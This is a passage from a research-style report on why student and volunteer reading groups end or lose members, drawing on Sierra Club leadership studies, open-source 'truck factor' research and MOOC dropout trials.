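The forecasts look pessimistic beside later evidence. The 2022 census suggested that roughly 7% of established groups ended each year. If groups had a 65% chance of surviving each change of organizers, that rate would mean organizers changed only about once every six years. Student organizers change far more often. Either the forecasts were too pessimistic, or the census estimate, which leaves out short-lived groups, missed many endings, or both. Because the estimate combines university and city groups, it can't show whether students were more optimistic than city organizers.

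Another explanation is that a university receives a new class of possible members every year. University groups in the survey reached more people on average and had more regular attendees, and organizers of larger groups tended to be more confident. But the differences between university and city groups were not statistically significant. A yearly intake also gives organizers more people to ask for help, but does little to make them willing to run the group. Despite UBC's strong first intake, only one participant wanted to facilitate the following term.

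Some of the students' confidence may have come from experience. A five-year-old university group has usually replaced its founders at least once, and groups that failed to do so were not around to answer the survey. A city group of the same age may still have its founder, who can only guess how it would do without them. The survey can't separate this explanation from the others. It is also unclear whether groups with more student members were more confident, because the published report states no correlation in one place and a positive one in another.

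### Leadership teams in civic associations

The best research on volunteer leadership teams is about the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organization whose local groups are run by elected volunteers. For *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), Andrews, Ganz and colleagues interviewed the leaders of these groups in 2003 and 2004 and surveyed their committees. They scored each committee on how much its members shared goals, planned together, collaborated and held one another accountable.

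Groups whose committees worked more closely as teams had more people taking part in their activities. This held after the researchers adjusted for membership, funds, local politics, the number of very active volunteers and the group's programme. In their fullest model, groups whose committees scored one standard deviation above average on teamwork had about 11% more participants, or three extra people in the median group of 27. Members of these committees also reported learning more leadership skills, which is the most relevant result for a handover. Teamwork had no clear link with attention from politicians and the press.

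The *LDP Final Report* (2012), from a later leadership project with the Sierra Club, found that the club's committees did not work as interdependent teams and that members tended to see themselves as individual activists with tasks to complete. A student group whose president, treasurer and events officer each work alone may be no better prepared to lose one of them than a group with a single organizer is to lose that person.

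*Leading Associations* (Baggetta, Han and Andrews, 2013) used data on 1,616 Sierra Club leaders and found that they gave more time when their teams worked interdependently, shared the work more equally and spent a smaller share of their time in meetings. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates the size of the effect with two imaginary leaders. The model predicts 8 hours of work a month from a highly motivated leader with plenty of free time on the worst kind of team, and 44 hours from a moderately motivated leader with a full-time job on the best kind. These are extreme combinations, and Baggetta told the magazine that no such people exist. The finding about meetings fits what happened at UBC, where Lucy and Josh stopped inviting the whole leadership team to every weekly meeting and found that this saved volunteers' time and made the meetings more productive.

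The results may apply only partly to students. The median committee member in the 2010 study was 54 and had been active in the club for seven years, which is enough time to learn to work with other people, while a student team may have two terms. It is also uncertain what causes what, because each group was studied at one point in time. Good teamwork may attract participants and committed leaders, but a thriving group may also make teamwork easier.

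Neither study measured whether groups survived. Andrews and colleagues also left out groups being reorganized for failing to meet minimum standards, such as having an elected committee. These were the groups most likely to have had a failed handover.

### Does planning a handover help a group survive?

There is no good evidence on whether succession plans help groups outlast their organizers. A group with several enthusiastic second-year students has people available to write a plan, and would probably have lasted without one. A group with one exhausted final-year organizer is likely to lack both a plan and a successor. Comparing groups that planned with groups that didn't would therefore make planning look useful even if it had no effect.

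We can't tell from the organizers' accounts whether planning early for succession helps a group survive. At UBC the founders planned for their departure and found successors. At Oxford the organizer regretted not starting earlier, yet the handover went well. The vegan club's founder made succession the top priority from the beginning and made repeated mistakes, but the club survived. All three groups lasted long enough for someone to write about their handovers. Antonio describes the evidence as anecdotal and claims only moderate confidence in the advice.

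Some precautions are worth taking even without better evidence because they require so little effort. Moving accounts to a shared email address takes an afternoon and prevents an otherwise certain loss. Asking a promising member in January whether they would like to run the group takes one conversation. It is less clear whether groups should copy Yale, because they would give up their most experienced organizer's final year as leader, and nobody has measured whether the smoother handover makes up for that.

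## What does open-source software show about depending on one person?

Nobody seems to have tracked a large number of student groups after their organizers leave. Researchers have done this for tens of thousands of open-source software projects, which also often depend on volunteers. Most of these projects rely on one or two people, and most don't recover when those people leave. In a study of very popular projects, 41% recovered, compared with 27% in a much larger study, where the figure would probably be lower under the first study's stricter definition of recovery.

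These rates don't apply directly to reading groups. Code stays useful after its author leaves, so its users have a reason to take over maintaining it, whereas a reading group leaves little behind. But a reading group is much easier to restart from scratch.

### Computing a truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them, though in practice they usually change jobs or lose interest. Avelino, Passos and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), estimate it from the history that software projects keep of every saved change, or "commit". They first score how far each developer is an author of each file:

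score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file counts for about as much as changing it seven times. Other people's changes lower the score, but each additional one lowers it by less. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

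The algorithm then repeatedly removes the remaining developer who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

Suppose a project has five files and three developers.

| File | History | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana created it and made 10 changes; Ben made 2 | Ana |
| 2 | Ana created it and made 4 changes; Ben made 12 | Ana and Ben |
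| 3 | Only Ana has worked on it | Ana |
| 4 | Only Ben has worked on it | Ben |
| 5 | Only Chloe has worked on it | Chloe |

On file 1, Ana scores 5.68 and Ben 2.85, so only Ana is an author. On file 2, Ben scores 4.74 and Ana 4.22. Ana's score is 89% of Ben's, so both count as authors. Ana is an author of three files, more than anyone else, so the algorithm removes her first. Files 2, 4 and 5, or 60% of the project, still have an author. Removing Ben as well leaves only file 5, or 20%, with an author, so the truck factor is two.

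If Ben had changed file 2 only twice, he would have scored 3.10 and would not have been one of its authors. Removing Ana would then have left only two of the five files with an author, so the truck factor would have been one.

The method treats all files as equally important, which can distort the result. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had an estimated truck factor of 250 when the analysis included thousands of short installation recipes from outside contributors, and two when it left them out. The method also doesn't account for how long ago someone wrote a file, and it can't show who answers users' questions or holds the passwords.

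### What happened when core developers left popular projects

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, applied the method to 1,932 projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code. They started with the 500 projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks) in each of six groups of programming languages, then dropped those with incomplete histories or less than two years of activity, and some that were not software or were labelled as unmaintained. The truck factor was one in 57% of the remaining projects and two in another 25%.

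A core-team departure happens when everyone counted in the truck factor has left. The researchers found that 315 projects (16%) had at least one, and 59% of the departures came in a project's first two years. Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new developer took on enough of the code to enter the truck factor. In 86% of these cases, only one person did so.

In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. In 41% they had all arrived afterwards, and 7% had some of each. Of the rescues, 64% came in the first year after the departure and 23% in the second.

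The researchers wrote to the new core developers, and 33 replied. Most knew the project was at risk when they stepped in, but only 5 of the 32 who explained their motives mentioned wanting to save it. Seventeen said they were using the software themselves, and 11 wanted to contribute to open source. When asked what had helped, 12 of 29 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, the most common answer.

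Seven of the 27 who answered named lack of time, the barrier mentioned most often. Five said they couldn't get permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the only people who could grant it had gone. But these 33 all succeeded, and someone who gave up after months of waiting for permission would not have received the survey, so the obstacles may stop more rescues than the answers suggest.

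### Why a larger study found far more departures

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found departures in almost nine out of ten.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| How they chose them | Among the most starred in their language | At least 20 stars, 10 contributors and two years of history |
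| Projects with a core-team departure | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that survived | 41% | 27% |
| Survivals that relied on one new core developer | 86% | 96% |

Among projects that lost their core team, 70% first did so within three years. The most common time was the first year.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers treated projects in which all activity stopped. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent commit. If a project's only developer makes its final commit in June 2015, that developer never counts as gone, however long the project stays inactive. But if someone else corrects a spelling mistake in July 2016, the developer counts as gone. The method could therefore detect a departure only when somebody else changed the code at least a year later, and such projects are probably the most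 likely to recover.

Nourry and colleagues counted a developer as gone after a year without commits, which appears to include projects where all commits stopped. A rough calculation suggests how much including such projects could change Avelino's figures. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) found that 13% of the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub had gone a year without a commit. The same share of Avelino's 1,932 projects would be about 240. Counting them all as departures without a rescue would raise the share of projects with a departure from 16% to as much as 29%, and lower the survival rate from 41% to as little as 23%.

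Silent projects could therefore explain all of the difference in survival, but less than a fifth of the difference in departures. The choice of projects probably explains much of the rest. A project with 20 stars has few users to keep its developers interested, while Avelino's projects were among the most popular in the world. The later study probably also followed many projects for longer, which gave their developers more time to leave.

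Even Nourry's sample leaves out most public code. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects, 84% of which have only ever had one developer. In 96% of the projects, one developer made at least half of the commits, though share of commits is a simpler measure than the truck factor. Many public projects are homework or personal experiments that nobody meant to maintain, so a survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing which projects it includes.

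The 27% may also be too high, because the researchers seem to have defined survival differently. Avelino and colleagues asked whether a project had recovered from its latest departure. Nourry and colleagues appear to count any project that ever recovered, even if it later lost its new core developer. They list 6,102 projects with two departures, 861 with three and 76 with four or more, which makes at least 8,052 repeat departures. A project can normally lose its core team again only after finding a new one, so about 8,000 of the 10,518 recoveries they counted were probably followed by another departure. That would leave roughly 2,500 projects that had recovered from their latest departure, or 8% of all projects that had a departure. The true figure could be higher, because some repeat departures may be the same developers coming back and leaving again.

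Long breaks complicate both studies. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year limit, they found that 18% of core developers had at some point returned after more than a year without a commit.

The two studies also differ on age. Avelino's surviving projects were younger than the others when their core developers left, with a median of three years compared with four, while Nourry's survivors were older. Projects that became inactive in their first year or two may explain the difference, since they would lower the typical age of the failures in Nourry's data but be missing from Avelino's. Neither result is a good reason to expect a young or an old reading group to recover more easily.

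### Is the danger a myth?

The full title of Nourry's preprint calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities. The results suggest otherwise, since 73% of the projects that lost their core team never found a new core developer. The text doesn't argue for the title's claim either, and describes core developers as vital to a project's longevity. The journal version, *Abandonment and Resilience* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2025), reports the same main findings but drops "myth" from the title.

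Many developers think the danger is exaggerated. In 2015, Avelino and colleagues asked developers of popular projects whether losing the people in the truck factor would cause trouble. Developers of 24 projects agreed, those of 6 partly agreed and those of 27 disagreed, usually because they thought others could take over. Two of the projects had already lost those people and carried on. When asked what would soften such a loss, developers most often mentioned documentation (36 answers), followed by an active community (15).

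The later survival rates suggest that this confidence is often misplaced. Anyone may legally take over an open-source project, but usually nobody does. A project that fails to replace its core developers can still be useful, though. In Avelino's 2019 study, the median project that did not survive still received 126 commits from minor contributors after its core team left, and people can keep using software that no longer changes.

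### Why projects fail

A departure may be the result of a project's decline rather than its cause. Coelho and Valente identified 104 failed projects by asking the maintainers of popular but inactive projects why they had stopped and by reading the notices that some had posted. The most common reason was that a competitor had replaced the project (27 projects), followed by the software no longer being needed (20), the main contributor's lack of time (18) or lack of interest (18), and outdated technology (14). Some projects had more than one reason.

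Lack of time, lack of interest and quarrels between developers accounted for 39 projects. A willing successor might have saved many of these, but could have done less for a project that Google or Apple had just made unnecessary. However, all the reasons come from the maintainers, who may find it easier to say that a competitor won than that they got bored. Coelho and Valente did not count a project as failed if its developers considered it finished, which 17 respondents did.

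On the pages of five failed projects, volunteers offered to join as core developers, but the owners either didn't reply or didn't accept. Owners transferred two other projects to new maintainers, who then made only minor changes. Coelho and Valente also looked at 348 projects that had nearly stopped, with five or fewer commits in a year. The next year, 182 of them failed and 35 showed signs of recovery, 14 of these after attracting new core developers.

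### Recent research on revival and turnover

Projects that appear dead may only be dormant. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, examined 750 scientific software projects that became active again after they appeared abandoned. Student coders read each project's history to work out why it had paused. Among projects with a pause to explain, they found too little evidence to tell in 52.5% of cases, attributed 14% to a maintainer's departure or burnout, and attributed 24% to the project having reached a stable release or other milestone. Anyone using old websites to explain why reading groups ended would probably also lack evidence.

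Recoveries often did not last. Of the 48 projects classified as rescued by a new contributor, 21% made a lasting recovery and 58% recovered but later declined again. Across the sample, the median pause was three months before a lasting recovery and six months before a temporary one. A shorter pause may make recovery easier, or healthier projects may pause for less time.

The evidence on who revives projects is less clear. In the cases where the researchers recorded who did the work, existing contributors outnumbered new ones by 2.7 to 1. But when they classified what had triggered each revival, they counted 60 cases of a new contributor stepping in and only 22 of the original maintainer returning. The two classifications measure different things and cover different projects, so they don't settle whether someone trying to revive a dormant project should look first to its old members.

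Having users seems to help a project survive. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, studied more than 18,000 projects and found that projects lasted longer when more software depended on them. Newer projects with academic participants didn't last as long. The researchers didn't test whether this was because students and postdocs move on, but there is an example of that in *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of the risks companies take when they rely on open source. One person recalls depending on a data-labelling tool until its developer graduated.

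AI coding tools may now be making succession harder. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes projects whose maintainers use AI to write code and no longer accept unsolicited code from outsiders, because checking a stranger's code takes longer than having an AI agent write it. Ladybird, a web browser, still welcomes bug reports and testing but has stopped taking code from the public. Many outsiders used to become maintainers by writing small changes and discussing them with the existing maintainers. A project could therefore produce more software while nobody learns to take it over. The change is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on whether projects survive.

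A reading group could make the same mistake if its organizer uses AI to prepare every summary and list of questions. The meetings may run more smoothly, but members will no longer learn to lead a session by preparing one.

### How far the comparison holds for reading groups

The main difference between an open-source project and a reading group is what remains after the person running it leaves. A program still works the next day, and people who rely on it have a practical reason to fix it. A reading group is useful mainly while people are meeting. UVic AI's reading group left a public list of topics and a chat channel containing session notes. These would save a new organizer some preparation, but a student can read the papers without reviving the group.

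Members who miss the discussions have a reason to restart them, like the developers who rescued software they were using, but there are far fewer of them and they have less time. A program's rescuer can live anywhere and may appear years later, while a campus group needs someone at the university who cares about the subject. More than a third of the rescues in Avelino's 2019 study came over a year after the departure, and by then many of a student group's former members would have graduated.

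These differences suggest that abandoned reading groups recover less often than abandoned software, but other differences suggest the opposite. A new maintainer has to understand thousands of lines of someone else's code and avoid breaking it for existing users. A new organizer needs a paper, a room and a few interested people, and can ignore what the previous group did. Developers also tend to leave without notice, while student organizers usually know years ahead when they will graduate.

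The truck factor needs adjusting for reading groups. A program can survive losing the people who wrote a third of its files, but a reading group may stop if it loses the only person who can do one essential job. Suppose four members can choose papers and lead discussions, but only one can book a room. An average over all the tasks would make the group look safe, yet its truck factor is one. An organizer can find these weak points by listing the essential tasks and counting how many people could do each one next week. Showing a second person how to book the room may be enough to fix this, just as Ben's work on one file raised the truck factor in the example.

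The software studies also support looking for a successor among people who already take part, and giving that person access before the organizer leaves. Student organizers give the same advice from experience, but the evidence from software is somewhat better. *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* (2025) recommends first deciding whether a project is ending, pausing or passing to someone else. An organizer who announces that decision at least lets members know that the group needs one of them to take over.

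The percentages are much less useful. Neither the 41% nor the 27% is a reasonable forecast for a reading group, since the two studies' results differ widely even for software.

### A reading group that has lasted with one main host

The *AISafety.com Reading Group* shows that a group that depends on one person can last. An early announcement, *AI Safety Reading Group*, is for a meeting on Wednesday 1 February, which matches the 2017 calendar. The group was already meeting weekly, and the host published slides and presented each article, so people could join without having read it. In a later post, also titled *AI Safety Reading Group*, newcomers are told to join by adding Søren Elverlin on Skype, and the guests listed include the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah.

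The group was still meeting more than eight years later. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327* announces a discussion of a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. The format had hardly changed. The group may have been meeting less often by 2026, since Alignment Ecosystem Development's directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists its meetings as fortnightly.

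Elverlin appears to have been the main host for most of this time, although others have helped. For *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the host and a member named Petr prepared a joint presentation about a chapter they disagreed about. The group might well stop if the host left, but a truck factor measures how much damage a departure would do, not how likely it is. A group with one host who stays for eight years will outlast a group with four organizers who all graduate next summer without successors.

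It is easier for this group's host to stay for a long time than it would be on a campus. The host does not have to leave at graduation, and the group meets online, so it needs no room and can draw members from anywhere. It also leaves more behind than most reading groups, because it posts recordings of its presentations on YouTube. A student could copy the simple format and the recordings, but would still have to leave at graduation.

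The group is also a single case, and it is worth describing because it lasted a long time. Nobody seems to have counted the online reading groups whose only host gave up after a few months.

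## Why do members stop coming partway through a term?

A group with a willing organizer can still run out of members before the end of term. The largest body of evidence on when learners give up comes from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are usually free and open to anyone. Many people who sign up for one never start, and dropout is highest early on. Finishing a chapter also seems to prompt some of the remaining students to leave. Asking students to plan their study time made them more active in the first weeks, but in the largest trial it didn't increase the number who finished.

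MOOC dropout is probably a better guide to when reading groups lose members than to how many they lose. Joining a MOOC takes a few clicks and nobody notices when a student stops, whereas members of a reading group meet in person and may feel they would be missed. But each departure from a small group can make the meetings less worthwhile for those who remain.

### The usual attendance curve

*Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (Jordan, 2015) collected public figures for 221 MOOCs. In the 129 courses with completion data, the median share of enrolled students who finished was 12.6%, with a range from 0.7% to 52.1%. About half of those who enrolled never showed up. Participation fell most in the first two weeks and then levelled out. But most of the weekly figures came from four-week courses, so they are little help in predicting attendance in week ten of a term.

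Jordan stopped adding courses in November 2013, but completion rates are still low, often below 15% according to Dai, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding MOOC Stopout Patterns*. Their own analysis covers 90 University of Pennsylvania courses with about 5.4 million enrolments between 2015 and 2025. They identified the last graded quiz or test each student submitted. On average, 18.7% of enrolled students stopped after the first assessment, compared with 7.3% after each later one.

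After that first loss, the share of students who stopped at each assessment decayed exponentially, falling by about 12% from one assessment to the next. Dai and colleagues calculated that share from everyone enrolled, not just those still taking part, so its decline doesn't show that students who stay become more committed. The same curve would appear if a steady 12% of the remaining students stopped after each assessment. Similarly, when groups that started together face a steady risk of closure, fewer close each year because fewer are left.

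The loss after the first assessment was too large to fit this curve, so it may have a different cause. Courses lost more students at that point if the first assessment had more questions, and fewer if a larger share of the questions asked for reflection. The researchers didn't account for subject, and a difficult subject might have both longer assessments and more dropouts. Still, a reading group could reasonably start with a short paper.

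Attendance at a small live course fell in a similar way. Intentional Society reports that a quarter of the people on its list never came to its weekly sessions, and another 20% dropped out or lost their place after attending once or twice. Attendance fell from almost 40 in the first week to around 20 in the second half. Only five people came to all nine sessions. The 20 or so at each later session came from a pool of about 30, so each person in that pool came about two weeks out of three on average. An organizer who counts everyone absent from one meeting as a dropout will therefore overestimate the losses.

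### Who counts as having started?

A completion rate depends heavily on its starting point, as the figures below show. These figures come from different courses, so the starting point explains only part of the variation.

| Starting point | Share who finished | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enrolled | 12.6% (median of 129 courses) | Jordan |
| People who intended to finish | 22% (average) | Reich (2014), reported by Jordan |
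| People who opened at least three items | 18% to 36%, depending on the course | Andor and colleagues |

The last row comes from four computing courses in *Do Planning Prompts Increase Educational Success?* (Andor, Fels and colleagues, 2018). Jordan's results imply something similar. If half of those who enrol never show up, a completion rate of 12.6% among everyone enrolled is about 25% among those who show up. Most people who intend to finish still don't, so casual browsers explain only part of the dropout.

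The same choice affects retention rates for reading groups. Suppose 60 students leave an email address at a September fair, 20 come to the first meeting and 10 come to the last. The group has kept 17% of the students who signed up, or half of those who came to the first meeting. It would also be unfair to compare Georgia Tech's technical cohorts, which kept about half their members, with the 12.6% for MOOCs, because the Georgia Tech students had applied for a place.

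Early sign-ups are a particularly poor guide to attendance. EdSurge's *Recipe for MOOC Completion* (2016) summarizes an analysis of 44 MOOCs in which people who registered months ahead were less likely to take part than those who registered just before the start. Those who registered one to three weeks ahead persisted the most. Sign-ups from a September fair may therefore be a poor predictor of who comes to a January course.

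The strongest predictor of completion in that analysis was willingness to fill in a survey before the course. Filling in a survey is unlikely to keep anyone attending for weeks, so it probably identified people who were already keen. A reading group that introduces an application form may see its completion rate rise because less committed students no longer count as starters.

### Do longer courses lose more people?

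Jordan found that longer courses had lower completion rates. Together, a course's length, its start date and whether students graded one another's work explained about 60% of the variation in completion. A smaller study of 16 courses found no relationship with length, but Jordan thinks it probably had too few courses to detect one.

Longer courses could have lower completion rates even if students were no more likely to leave in any given week. If a tenth of the students still enrolled leave each week, 66% remain after four weeks and 28% after twelve. The extra weeks alone might therefore explain the difference in Jordan's data. Courses of different lengths also cover different subjects and attract different students.

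Jordan suggests splitting long courses into shorter modules. This would probably raise the completion rate of each module, but it wouldn't necessarily keep more people for the whole term. It would also add more points where a module ends, and students seem especially likely to leave just after finishing something.

### Chapter endings, exams and holidays

Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020), in *Going over the cliff*, studied 12,913 students in a Harvard astronomy MOOC about the search for life on planets outside the solar system. They excluded those who skipped units and followed the remaining 11,721 through 16 units in four chapters. They then compared dropout between chapters with the dropout they would have expected at that point without a new chapter.

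Students were more likely to leave after finishing a chapter. The estimated odds of dropping out were about 1.9 times as high at that point, although the coefficient in the paper's results table implies about 1.4. The probability of leaving rose by 2 percentage points at the first chapter ending, 2.5 at the second and 3.6 at the third. The effect was similar in a programming course, where the odds were about twice as high, but there was no clear evidence that it grew as the course went on.

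Chen and colleagues suggest that finishing a chapter gives students a sense of closure. Someone who has finished the astronomy chapter may have learned what they came for and have little interest in the chemistry that follows. The researchers didn't ask students why they left, and the two courses had only five chapter endings in total.

A semester break could have a stronger effect than the gap between chapters of a MOOC, where a student can start the next chapter the same evening. A break interrupts the habit of coming, and members may return with a class or a job at the meeting time. A long summer has both problems, and some members graduate before it ends. Exams compete for the hours members would spend reading.

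An exam period may also do less harm than a chapter ending, because a member who misses two weeks to revise can come back. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in reading groups. Applications at the University of British Columbia dropped in the second term, and UVic AI's reading group returned after its breaks, but neither fact shows how many regular members stopped coming.

An organizer could measure the effect of a break with an attendance list. They would count the regular members who missed both of the first two meetings after the break, and compare that with the number lost over a similar number of meetings in the middle of term. A single group would have too few members for a reliable answer, but a dozen groups could combine their lists.

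To reduce dropout between chapters, Chen and colleagues recommend ending each chapter with an unanswered question and a preview of the next one. They didn't test this, and both courses already used some of these methods. A reading group could choose the first paper, date and presenter for the next term before the current one ends. This would take a few minutes and give at least the presenter a reason to return.

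### Do planning prompts help?

Many dropouts had meant to finish, so researchers have tried asking students to plan when and how they will study. Yeomans and Reich (2017), in *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, asked some students in three Harvard MOOCs open-ended questions about their plans. Completion rose by 29%, which would raise a 10% completion rate to about 13%. The effect was largest among students who were also enrolled in traditional schools.

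Baker, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Does Inducing Students to Schedule Lecture Watching in Online Classes*, ran a randomized trial in an online course that counted towards a university degree. Students who could schedule their lecture watching in advance scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the first quiz. The gain was substantial, but it came early, and a quiz score doesn't measure persistence. Students also have more reason to finish a course for credit than to keep attending a voluntary group.

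An earlier experiment by Baker and others, in a MOOC, had worse results. Andor and colleagues report that the researchers emailed students a link to a scheduling tool, which only 13% used. The completion rate among students sent the link was 52% lower than in the control group. Andor and colleagues describe the effect as small, presumably because few students in either group finished.

Andor and colleagues then tested the same prompt in four MOOCs with 15,574 participants. Early in each course, a pop-up asked a random half of the students to choose a time for their next session and offered them an email reminder. The other half saw a short encouraging message. In the first course, 21.2% of students with the planning prompt earned a certificate, compared with 17.8% of the others, a relative gain of 19%. In the next three courses, the estimated effects were slightly negative. Across all four,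 the prompt had no clear effect, and the data were consistent with anything from a 7% fall to a 3% rise.

The largest test, *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020), covered about 250,000 students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. According to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), it ran from September 2016 to May 2019 and tested five exercises that students completed in a survey before the course. Three involved planning ahead, including one in which students chose someone to hold them accountable. In another, students wrote about how finishing the course reflected their values. The researchers assigned the exercises at random, gave some students none, and registered their predictions in advance.

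None of the five exercises significantly raised overall completion. The planning exercises made students more active at first, but the increase began to fade after a week or two (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*). Writing about values raised completion among students in less developed countries by almost 3%, but only in courses where those students had been finishing much less often than others. In some courses without such a gap, it had the opposite effect.

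*System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning* (Asanov, Asanov and colleagues, 2023) describes later trials with more than 45,000 high school students in Ecuador, whose results were also discouraging. According to a summary from Innovation Growth Lab, asking students to plan and team up with peers had no significant effect. The students took part through their schools, so their reasons for stopping may have differed from those of adult volunteers.

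### Why the early results looked better

A small trial can produce a convincing result for a small effect only by overestimating it. Suppose a prompt raises completion from 12% to 13%. With 1,000 students in each group, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a difference would need to be about 2.9 points to be statistically significant. Any trial of that size that found a significant improvement would therefore report an effect nearly three times the true one, or larger. With 50,000 students in each group, a difference of 0.4 points would be enough.

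The 29% gain probably wasn't due to chance alone. The Harvard Gazette reports a gain of that size among committed students who were fluent in English, in an earlier study of 60,000 students that is apparently the same one. Such students may respond to a planning prompt when others don't. Having many students also doesn't make up for having few courses, because something unusual about a course can affect everyone in it.

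In the first course of Andor's study, the reminders that came with the planning prompt may have helped because a platform error meant that students received only about half the usual emails from the teaching team. The result could also have been a fluke, since the data were consistent with an effect anywhere from zero to 38%. The researchers point out that they would have reached a seriously misleading conclusion if they had stopped after that course.

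Other research on small behavioural prompts, often called nudges, has the same problem. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, including all those run by two large US nudge teams. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the teams' trials. Some of the gap may come from differences in what was tested, but an organizer should still expect much less from a nudge than the first published result suggests.

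The quality of students' plans might also matter. *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?* examined 650 plans from 15 MOOCs. Students who named a time of day were more likely to finish, but only 25% named one. Prompts might therefore fail because most people write vague plans. But people with a regular routine may find it easier both to name a time and to finish a course. Andor and colleagues note that plans focused on time were also unsuccessful in the earlier Harvard trial.

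Planning prompts probably help a reading group even less, because the group already sets a time and place for everyone. An organizer can ask members in week one which other commitments might clash with the meeting, since asking takes little effort. But this is a much weaker measure than a deposit, required attendance or a facilitated cohort, and members can't foresee an essay deadline that a lecturer announces in week six.

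### When too few people are left

If five people leave a reading group of eight, the other three may decide that the discussion is no longer worth having. A MOOC that loses 88% of its 10,000 students still has 1,200, who can watch the same videos as before. Dropout research treats each student's decision as separate, so it misses how departures affect the people who remain.

In a 1978 book, the economist Thomas Schelling used attendance at faculty seminars as an example of critical mass, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. Semeshenko, Garapin and colleagues give a simple version of Schelling's "dying seminar" in *Coordination and self-organization in social systems*. Each person finds the meeting worthwhile only if attendance, counting themselves, reaches their own threshold. A seminar can therefore end even though most members would have kept coming if enough others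 had.

Nobody seems to have measured the minimum workable size of a reading group, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a useful discussion needs four people, and the group has eight members, including an organizer who always comes. Of the other seven, two want at least three people at a meeting, two want five, one wants six and two want seven. Everyone comes in week 4. Then one of the members who want three and one of those who want five take two weeks off to revise for exams.

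| Week | People at the meeting | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Two members leave to revise for two weeks |
| 5 | 6 | The two who want seven people stop coming |
| 6 | 4 | One who wants five and the one who wants six stop coming; the two revising return |
| 7 | 4 | The returning member who wants five stops coming |
| 8 | 3 | Nobody else leaves, but the group is below its minimum |

Only two people had exams, and both came back, but the group lost five members. If only one person had been away, seven would have come in week 5. That would have been enough for everyone to keep coming, and the group would have returned to eight.

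Irregular attendance can also take a group below its minimum, especially after a few members leave. If eight members each come two weeks out of three, independently of one another, fewer than four people will come to about 9% of meetings. If three members leave for good and the other five keep the same habits, the figure rises to 54%.

In the example, members judge the group only by its last meeting and don't talk to one another. An email explaining that two people will be back in a fortnight might have kept the others coming. Semeshenko and colleagues found some support for this in a laboratory game with 16 players per session. Players earned the most by attending a "seminar" that reached their attendance threshold, and nothing by attending one that didn't. When they could see one another's thresholds and choices, everyone was attending by the second of 15 rounds. When they knew only their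 own thresholds and how many people had attended before, they reached full attendance more slowly. When they knew less than that, attendance settled below the maximum or kept fluctuating.

None of the laboratory seminars died out, even when players had the least information. But the players were paid, had no exams and stayed in the room for all 15 rounds, so the game may understate the risk to real groups.

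Organizers can also reassure members by making their commitments conditional. *Catalyst* (2014) describes pledges that take effect only if enough other people sign up. Before a break, an organizer could ask members to promise to come to the first meeting back if at least five people make the same promise. Members would then be less likely to find an empty room, though some might still break the promise.

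The same reasoning suggests that a short-lived boost could be worth more to a reading group than to a MOOC. If a reminder brings six people instead of four to the second and third meetings, some of them may keep coming after the reminder wears off because the meetings are fuller. *Virtual smarts*, a thesis that includes a study of 763 groups on the event website Meetup, found that groups with good attendance at their first meeting did better in the long run. The thesis attributes this to the confidence that good attendance gave organizers, but a group on a popular subject would probably draw more people to its first meeting and last longer anyway.

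## Which meeting formats keep attendance up?

Groups and courses that ask members to commit to regular attendance, a deposit or a project generally keep more of them. How much the format itself contributes is hard to tell, because demanding courses attract keener people and often select among them. Medical journal clubs provide the longest record. Clubs that require attendance get more of it, but in one specialty where most clubs require it, only half the members attend on average.

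### Medical journal clubs

A journal club is a regular meeting where doctors discuss research papers. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs* (Moro and Bhandari, 2007) traces the idea to students in London who met above a baker's shop between 1835 and 1854 to read journals or play cards. Most members today are residents, doctors training in a specialty at a hospital.

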